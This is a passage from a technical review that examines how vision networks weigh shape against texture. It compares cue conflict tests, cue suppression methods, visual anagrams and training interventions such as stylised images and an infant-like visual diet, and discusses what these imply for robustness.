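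Some kinds of network fall outside the typical range, so the preference for texture is common but not universal, and it varies with training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and for two of them the score did not differ reliably from 50%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models, which learn to produce pictures as well as label them, as leaning much more towards shape than standard convolutional networks, with large differences between objects. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in small classifiers when their training also uses language.

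### Texture in the background

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, so the cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin around it, where the original photograph had a white background. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours texture, because convolutional networks add up evidence from every part of a picture.

Experiments strongly support the objection. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested a standard ResNet-50 and changed only the test pictures. They kept the style-transferred texture on the object but replaced the background with plain white or a landscape, and in some versions also shrank the object. The table gives the shape bias they measured and, calculated from their figures, the share of all pictures that matched each cue.

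| Test picture | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue conflict image | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

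The same network switches from a clear texture bias to a clear shape bias when the background is white. Shrinking the object strengthens the effect, because halving its width leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the outline. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the background texture back in, the texture bias increased with it.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect on a much larger scale in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Removing texture from the background consistently and substantially raised shape bias across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as the one from training networks on stylised images, a method designed to make them rely on shape.

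This doesn't establish 66.3% as the network's true shape bias, because a white background both removes texture and gives the object a crisp outline that the original conflict image lacked, and both changes favor shape. The size of the shift shows that a shape-bias score depends on the pictures as well as the network. It is harder to attribute the difference between networks and people to the backgrounds, because the participants saw the same texture-filled backgrounds as the networks and still followed shape 95.9% of the time.

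Wolff and Wolff also tested whether convolutional networks rely more on texture when shape and texture are equally prominent. They trained a ResNet-18 on artificial pictures in which each category was a pair of simple items, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. The ten items were three shapes, three textures and four colours. After training, they showed the network new pairings, such as the plus sign from one category with the circle from another, and its answer showed which item it relied on more. It favoured whichever items covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the large and small items reversed these preferences, whether the items were shapes, textures or colours. The network also relied less on an item if its appearance varied between pictures, if it resembled another item, or if it was sometimes missing.

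Wolff and Wolff conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent preference for any type of cue. Their results on simple pictures support that, but they do not imply that the networks treat the cues equally in photographs. An animal's fur covers more pixels than its outline, so a network that favours whatever covers more pixels will often favour texture.

### Whether the cues are recognisable

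A fair test of two cues also requires that both be present and recognisable, and that neither contain the other. Style transfer meets these conditions poorly. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs, where the supposed texture also includes colours and recognisable pieces of chair.

Kim and colleagues looked for such mixing in the networks' results. For each category, they compared how accurately networks recognised the shape in conflict images with how accurately they recognised silhouettes and line drawings. Shape accuracy on the conflict images was correlated with accuracy on line drawings, which contain local contours, but had little correlation with accuracy on silhouettes, which isolate the overall outline. A "shape" answer may therefore depend on a few well-preserved parts. Texture accuracy on the conflict images was also correlated with accuracy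 on the pictures that contained only shape, so contours probably contribute to some "texture" answers too.

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each conflict image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another far less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have favoured shape in the original experiment partly because they could not identify some of the textures. In the study by Geirhos's group, a separate group of five people recognised nearly all the source textures when shown the textures alone, so much of the difficulty probably arises when style transfer merges a texture with an object.

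Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the icons on the answer screen, which were silhouettes of the 16 objects, led unsure participants to look for a matching shape. Their own participants chose from a list of words but did not see conflict images, so their study does not measure how much the icons mattered. The icons could also have contributed to the shape answers of the people whom Geirhos's group had told to go by texture.

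### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that identifies 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. A network's score can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

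When Wolff and Wolff reduced the object from half size to quarter size, for example, shape bias rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.1%, while the share of pictures in which the network recognised the shape fell from 50% to 38%.

Restricting the possible answers can also distort the score. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a picture with a cat's shape. If the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for recognising the cat, although its first choice was "rabbit". Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks recognised an average of 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures with restricted answers, but only 4% and 21% when every ImageNet label counted. Putting these averages into the formula gives shape biases of 40% and 16%.

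Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 pictures for each. For the shape pictures, a program finds the object, smooths its surface and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains.

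The test counts how high the correct label ranks among all the network's labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

N is the number of pictures, and r_i is the rank of the correct label for picture i. If the correct labels for three pictures rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. Kim and colleagues report the two sensitivities separately and also compute a preference, which is one sensitivity divided by the sum of both.

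By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue conflict images. All the OpenCLIP networks tested preferred shape, as did all the versions of DINOv2, which learns without labels. Among ResNet-50s that differ only in their training, those that favour texture on cue conflict images tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, but among networks of different designs, the more accurate ones tend to favour shape. Measuring sensitivity to each cue separately helps explain this discrepancy. With REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate ResNet-50s were better at recognising both cues.

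REFINED-BIAS is better at measuring what a network can recognise, but none of its pictures contains two competing cues, so it cannot show which cue the network would follow. The 49% also depends on the choice of categories, since Kim and colleagues picked ten that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture. Their main argument that the new test is more accurate is that its results change as expected with different training methods. For instance, methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the preference for shape. This argument is partly circular, because the expectations are assumptions about what the methods do.

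Networks still differ from people on these cleaner pictures. People recognised more of the shapes (99%) than of the textures (87%), whereas convolutional networks averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures. But the shapes were white contours on black, which look less like photographs than patches of real surface do, and this may account for some of the networks' difficulty with them.

### Removing one cue at a time

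Burgert and colleagues avoid conflict altogether. They suppress one kind of cue in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
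- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and could answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and several of the networks kept, as a percentage.

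| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
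| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, though they kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They add that better training can greatly reduce this reliance, since the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% after modern training and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. A newer network does not always keep more, since EfficientNet kept 24%.

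This need not contradict the cue conflict result. Like the toy classifier in the first section, a network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree and still classify ordinary photographs well without texture.

The scoring rule widened the gap between people and networks. A network's answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%, while people picked the best option. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's highest-scoring category instead, ConvNeXtV2, the best convolutional network, kept 75% without local shape, almost the same as people. The standard ResNet-50 still lost heavily, keeping 36%.

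How much a network relies on texture or shape also depends on the set of categories. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore seems to matter more when a network must separate dog breeds than when it only has to recognise a dog, although the 16-category test also used unusually easy photographs. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 categories. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have striking patterns. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

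### Is a 37-pixel patch texture or local shape?

Much of the disagreement is over whether to call the structure inside a small patch texture or shape. The pieces of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly wider than the patches BagNet-33 uses. Geirhos and colleagues cite the BagNets as evidence that local texture is enough to classify ImageNet images, whereas Burgert and colleagues would class an eye or a beak in such a patch as local shape.

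The shuffling test cannot settle the question, because a network that does not use overall shape could produce the same pattern of results. Suppose a network uses only structures 33 pixels wide and not their arrangement. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel piece at only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, so the fine shuffle cuts through about 98% of these windows. The coarse shuffle, with pieces 75 pixels wide, leaves about a third of them whole. The network could therefore lose most of its accuracy under the fine shuffle and much less under the coarse one, as the standard ResNet-50 did. Whether such a network relies on "local shape" or "local texture" depends on how those terms are defined.

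The measurements that Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods have the same ambiguity. One is how much brightness varies within windows 11 pixels wide. By this measure, shuffling leaves texture completely intact. That is true of fine fur, but shuffling would cut up the bottles in the bottle texture that Geirhos's group used. The filter meant to remove texture keeps strong edges, so bold stripes can survive it, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some texture remains. The 80% that ResNet-50 kept is therefore its accuracy on images with less fine detail but some remaining texture.

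The two groups still disagree about how much the finest surface detail contributes. Smoothing it away reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the 16 categories by about a fifth. A network that recognised objects by fine surface grain alone would have lost more. Both groups' results fit a network that depends mainly on structures larger than individual hairs and smaller than a third of the picture.

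### Does shuffling add misleading edges?

Shuffling also adds straight edges that belong to no object, wherever two unrelated blocks meet. A 3 by 3 grid has four such lines and a 6 by 6 grid has ten, so the condition with the greatest loss of accuracy also has two and a half times as much false edge. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these blocks may themselves affect networks, and that modern training often includes similar alterations, such as blanking out a rectangle of the picture. The newer networks may therefore score higher partly because they were trained on images with artificial edges.

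Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replaced shuffling with a smooth warp that bends the picture without cutting it. They suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur, which smooths everything equally. More generally, they pointed out that if a shuffle destroys most of the information about an object while a filter removes only a little, accuracy will fall further under the shuffle, whichever cue the network relies on more.

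To put the two alterations on a common scale, Jiang and colleagues estimate how much each one blurs the distinctions between categories. They describe every picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales and in different regions. Then they calculate J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. Their index is the proportion of J that an alteration removes:

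SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J is 2.0 for the original photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the index is 0.25. The researchers compare a blur and a warp only when their indices are similar.

All five convolutional networks in the study kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping of comparable strength, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded. The paper gives separate figures for only one pair of settings, where the difference was modest. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under the blur and 72% under the warp, and the five networks averaged 68% and 72%. EfficientNet kept slightly more under the blur (75%) than under the warp (73%), but the index did not match these two settings for strength. Vision transformers averaged about 84% under both.

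The reversal depends on the index, which may be inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 photographs to choose the directions that best separate the categories and to calculate J for the originals. With up to 512 numbers per photograph, this can make the original categories look more distinct than they are. The blur also weakens contours. At the settings above, it reduced one measure of contour survival to 57% of its original value, compared with 86% for the bilateral filter of Burgert and colleagues. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to missing texture may therefore come from damaged shape. Their study is good evidence that the ranking of shape and texture can change with the method of suppression, but weaker evidence about which ranks higher.

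### Recognising the whole object

All these methods compare shape with texture, and most don't separate an object's outline from its parts. Doshi and colleagues test the arrangement of the parts directly, using visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

A diffusion model generates the pairs. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges. To make an anagram, it estimates at each step which noise to remove to make the picture more like a wolf. It then rearranges the picture's pieces and estimates which noise to remove to make that version more like an elephant. It puts the second estimate back in the original order, adds it to the first, and uses the result for the next step. The final picture is a compromise that looks like a wolf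 in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network earns a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, and its Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer, so it would never earn a point. Becoming worse at recognising textures can raise a network's shape bias, but it does not raise this score.

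The best of 86 networks came close to human performance. A version of SigLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, scored 77.8%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Many networks that do well on ordinary photographs therefore make little use of the arrangement of parts in this test.

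A high shape bias does not guarantee a high anagram score. The two measures had a correlation of 0.64 across the networks, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training and of a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer. Maps of the image regions that influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images show that it often still responded to small, detailed fragments. This likely explains the result, because the network could have lost its preference for the original textures without learning to combine parts into a whole.

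Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with IllusionBench, a collection of scenes whose elements together form a larger shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures. One trained on stylised images reached only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias, while Lu and colleagues' own network, trained on pictures that gradually became sharper, reached 36.2%. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, scored between 12% and 21% even when told to look for a shape. These models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

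The anagrams have a weakness too, because the seams between pieces differ in the two arrangements and a network might recognise an animal from a seam alone. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, which can use the seams but not the overall arrangement. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. This makes the seam explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the anagrams look like paintings and BagNets trained on photographs may recognise paintings badly. Having few paintings in its training data may also have lowered ResNet-50's score, while the captioned web pictures used to train other networks probably included many.

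A further experiment is harder to explain by familiarity because it changes the network and keeps the pictures the same. Doshi and colleagues took a version of DINOv2 that had scored 61.1% and restricted self-attention, the step that passes information between image patches in a transformer. The score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches within two steps of it, but hardly changed when it could draw only on patches farther away. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that high-scoring networks also preserve information about each patch's position into their deeper layers, while long-range exchanges add context to what each patch represents.

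## Why does training favour local texture, and can that be changed?

After ordinary training, most convolutional networks classify cue conflict images more often by texture than by shape. Researchers have attributed this preference to the training photographs, the training procedure and the design of the networks. If the photographs are the cause, the same network should switch to shape once the textures in its training pictures no longer indicate the category. If the procedure is the cause, the preference should change when researchers crop or recolour the same photographs differently, or train the network on another task. If the design is the cause, the preference should persist through all these changes and weaken only when the network's wiring changes. More than one explanation can be right, since a design could favour texture and suitable training pictures could still override that tendency.

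Most of the evidence consists of shape-bias scores, which vary with the test pictures, so small differences mean little.

### Painting over the texture

To test the role of the training photographs, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is redrawn in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. Two cats may have the brushwork of different paintings, so texture no longer helps to predict the category.

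The method is a faster kind of style transfer than the one behind the cue conflict images. It uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map F, and replaces the photograph's values with the painting's:

F_new = σ_painting · (F − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

Suppose a detector's map for the photograph is (1, 3, 1, 3), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new map is (6, 14, 6, 14). The high and low responses stay where they were, which preserves the contours. A second network then turns the altered maps back into a picture.

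Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained and tested networks on each collection in turn. These networks included BagNets, which classify images using only small patches. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → stylised | Stylised → stylised | Stylised → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
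| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

ResNet-50 does poorly on stylised pictures after training on ordinary photographs, but after training on stylised pictures it does well on ordinary photographs, scoring 82.6%. The comparison is not quite even, because the stylised training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and some of the 82.6% could be left over from that. Probably not much of it is. BagNet-9 also started from ImageNet weights and scored only 10.9% on ordinary photographs after stylised training, so this training can erase most of what a network learned before.

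Stylising removes much of the information that BagNets use in small patches. With patches 9 pixels wide, accuracy fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on the stylised version, while the unrestricted ResNet-50 lost only 14 points. A network therefore needs larger regions to do well on stylised pictures, but not necessarily the whole outline. BagNet-33, whose patches each cover about 2% of the picture, still reached 48.9%, when guessing would give 0.5%, so plenty of local contour evidently survives stylising.

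Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their experiment shows that a network of this design can learn a strong preference for shape. But because stylised training makes texture useless for classification, the experiment can't show whether the design also favours texture when both cues are useful.

### Cropping, recolouring and the training task

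During training, a network usually receives only part of each photograph. The standard procedure crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this encourages the use of texture, because a small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but only part of the outline.

They trained four kinds of network with random crops and again with crops from the centre of the picture. Central crops raised shape bias in all four, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. They also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, in ResNet-50's case from 76.6% to 70.7%. (These accuracies count only the network's first choice.)

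The researchers then distorted the colours of the training pictures, blurred them and added noise, applying each change to a random half of the pictures. Noise had the largest effect of any single change, raising ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%. Rotating pictures by a quarter or half turn had no effect, so not every kind of variety helps. The effects added up when the researchers combined the changes. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

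| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
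| + changes to three quarters of the pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the network did not reach its final score of 62.2% only by getting worse at textures. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The photographs and their labels stayed the same throughout, so a large part of the texture bias comes from how the training program handles them.

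Changing the task had less effect. Hermann and colleagues reasoned that ImageNet's labels might force a network to use texture, since many dog breeds have similar outlines, so they compared training on labels with tasks that need none. Shape bias was 32.3% in a ResNet-50 trained to tell which way up a photograph was, and 21.9% in one trained on labels. Exemplar and SimCLR both teach a network to match altered copies of the same photograph, but shape bias was 14.4% with Exemplar and 37.0% with SimCLR. SimCLR also blurs the copies and distorts their colours. A network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations scored 40.4%, so SimCLR's high score probably comes more from the alterations than from the task.

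This is a weak test of the idea about dog breeds, because the researchers had to train the last layers of each network on ImageNet's labels to get category answers. A network that had learned its features without labels could still acquire a preference for texture at that stage.

### Imitating infant vision

Lu and colleagues trained their high-scoring networks on a schedule called the developmental visual diet, in which the pictures start out like a newborn's view and gradually improve. The researchers set three kinds of degradation using curves they fitted to decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

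Blur stands in for poor acuity. For a picture w pixels wide, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where x is acuity as opticians measure it. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what others see from 600. At that acuity, a picture 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels, and at 20/20 only 0.3 pixels.

For contrast, the program splits the picture into waves with a Fourier transform and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

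T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the simulated age in months. The constant β sets how strict the threshold is at birth, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. At simulated birth, with C at 0 and β at 0.0001, the program removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. For colour, the program mixes the picture with a greyscale copy and gradually increases the share of colour.

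Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a small image collection and chose three. They then applied these without further tuning to ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version, in which each pass through the pictures represents two months of life, raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The version chosen for its use of shape reached a shape bias of 90%. The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other designs, including both convolutional networks and transformers.

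Two controls help explain the effect. In one, a network received the same degradations in random order. It relied on shape less than the network trained in the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training, so the order matters as well as the degradations themselves. In the other, the researchers applied the degradations separately. Shape bias was 85% with the full diet, 73% with contrast alone, 41% with blur alone and 34% with standard training. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between contrast and blur is too wide to dismiss easily.

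Earlier work had concentrated on blur, so the importance of contrast was unexpected. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry most of an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture, even at low frequencies. If so, the contrast step works partly by removing texture from the early training pictures, much as Stylized-ImageNet does by replacing it with the styles of paintings. The diet would then support the view that the preference for texture comes from the training pictures, whether or not real infants learn to use shape in this way.

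Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a related schedule in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. Their networks learned without labels from videos of objects, with the frames in their natural order. During training, the videos went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They too conclude that the stages of infant vision help a network see robustly.

### Is convolution to blame?

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that more data and augmentation will never remove the texture bias of feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass a picture through their layers once, without feedback. Small receptive fields favour local statistics over long-range structure. Pooling merges neighbouring responses so that small shifts make no difference, which discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. In Kayyam's view, altered training pictures may change a network's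 answers, but they leave this mechanism intact, and the preference for texture returns when the pictures change again.

Kayyam's evidence comes from networks trained on pictures 28 pixels wide, in which every square was striped and every circle dotted, so either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. The objects varied in size and position, and the training used no augmentation. The networks were nearly perfect on new pictures of the same kind, but when the textures were swapped, they classified by texture and their accuracy fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

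A preference for texture can therefore arise without ImageNet and without random crops. But the experiment does not show that convolution is the cause, because Kayyam also trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, and both also did better with texture alone. The first units of a multilayer perceptron receive the whole picture and have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The task itself may favour texture, because a circle fills 79% of the square around it, so the two shapes differ only at the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole object. Wolff and Wolff's finding that networks favour whatever covers more pixels would predict the same result.

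The preference for texture can disappear when the task is more evenly balanced between the two cues. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on Navon's figures, either to name the large letter or to name the small ones. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and in less time. This experiment measures how easily a network learns a cue when only that cue gives the right answer, whereas Kayyam's measures which cue a network uses when either would. An architecture could learn shape well and still use texture when either cue is enough.

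The training results count against Kayyam's prediction. ResNet-50, a feed-forward convolutional network, reached a shape bias of 62% with ordinary augmentation, 81% with stylised pictures and 90% with the infant diet. An experiment in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) suggests that even standard training teaches a network a good deal about shape. The researchers froze all the convolutional weights of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, then used stylised pictures to retrain only the multipliers and offsets with which certain layers rescale each detector's responses. The number of cue conflict images the network classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, because it already had the detectors it needed but had given them little weight.

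The argument is stronger if it is about an object's whole form rather than scores on cue conflict images. In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most apparent shape bias to local fragments of contour. Stylised training fits this description, since it raises shape bias but hardly improves recognition of visual anagrams. The infant diet fits it less well. On IllusionBench, which hides shapes in scenes, the diet quadrupled ResNet-50's score to more than twice the 17.1% scored by the best vision transformer that Lu and colleagues tested. Changing the training images helped more here than changing the architecture, although the network still missed most of the shapes.

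Changing the network's design directly has given mixed results. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that uses local self-attention in place of every convolution. Its shape bias was 20.2%, slightly below the ordinary version's 23.2%. Among three networks modelled on the primate visual system, one with recurrent connections had a shape bias of 36.7%, but the one that best matched measurements of brains and behaviour had a shape bias of only 20.3%. Kayyam found that a convolutional network with sparse activity followed shape more on the squares and circles, but not on textured digits or clothes.

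Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the pooling that Kayyam blames. Max-pooling keeps the largest response in a small window. Dilation adds gaps between the positions sampled, so a 3 by 3 window with a dilation of 2 takes its nine values from an area 5 pixels wide. The researchers made this change in a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, froze its convolutional weights, and then trained a new final layer on each of six small collections.

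Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes and from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs. It fell on the other four collections, slightly on sketches (54.5% to 53.6%) and heavily on dog breeds (71.5% to 58.7%). Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they did not test the network on cue conflict images, and the loss on sketches does not fit that interpretation. The frozen layers had been trained with undilated pooling, so the change may instead have damaged the features they compute. A network trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions from the start is better evidence that the design matters. It gained 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but lost 26.5 on dog breeds.

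A network's design has some influence on which cue it prefers, but the largest changes in shape bias so far have come from changing the training images, without changing the convolutions.

### Does more shape bias make a classifier more accurate or robust?

Geirhos and colleagues expected that relying on shape would help classifiers with degraded pictures, because noise, rain and snow disturb fine texture more than outlines. Their results with mixed training seem to confirm this. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised pictures had an error score of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, compared with 76.7 after standard training. After further training on ordinary photographs, it was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet (76.7% against 76.1%), and an object detector built from it scored 75.1 instead of 70.7.

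The network trained only on stylised pictures did not benefit more overall, despite its shape bias of 81%. It withstood most of the distortions in Geirhos and colleagues' own tests better than the standard network, though not blurring. But its accuracy on ImageNet was only 60.2%, and its detector scored 70.6, no better than the standard one. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists its error on ImageNet-C as 77.3, slightly worse than the 75.0 for the standard network in that paper. Its preference for shape did not protect it from imperceptible changes either, since its accuracy on one kind of adversarial example was 5.6%, compared with 17.1% for the standard network.

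Stylising training pictures hides their original texture but also makes them more varied. Mummadi and colleagues separated these two effects. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet categories, and some of the networks also trained on edge maps, white contours on black with no texture. All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

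| Pictures used besides ordinary photographs | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but did not make the network more robust. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the standard one. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted photographs is close to zero (−0.04, calculated from the table). Styles taken from other photographs improved robustness nearly as much as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training makes networks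 robust because it is strong augmentation, and that the shape bias is a by-product.

The study shows that a higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, and that a network can become robust with only a modest shape bias. It does not rule out a real benefit of shape, because edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them might do some harm that cancels the benefit.

The same doubt applies to the infant diet. Under the strongest distortions, Lu and colleagues' network was about twice as accurate as the standard one for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for defects such as heavy compression. Its success with blur is unsurprising because it was trained on blurred pictures, but it was not trained on noise or snow. Lu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the network's use of shape. However, contrast development was the main source of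 both the shape bias and the robustness, so their results cannot show whether one caused the other.

Li and colleagues started from the idea that a classifier should use both cues. Without texture it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange, and without shape a network may take a fur coat for a cat. They used style transfer to combine random pairs of training photographs, such as the shape of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and gave each combination a mixed label:

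label = γ · (shape category) + (1 − γ) · (texture category)

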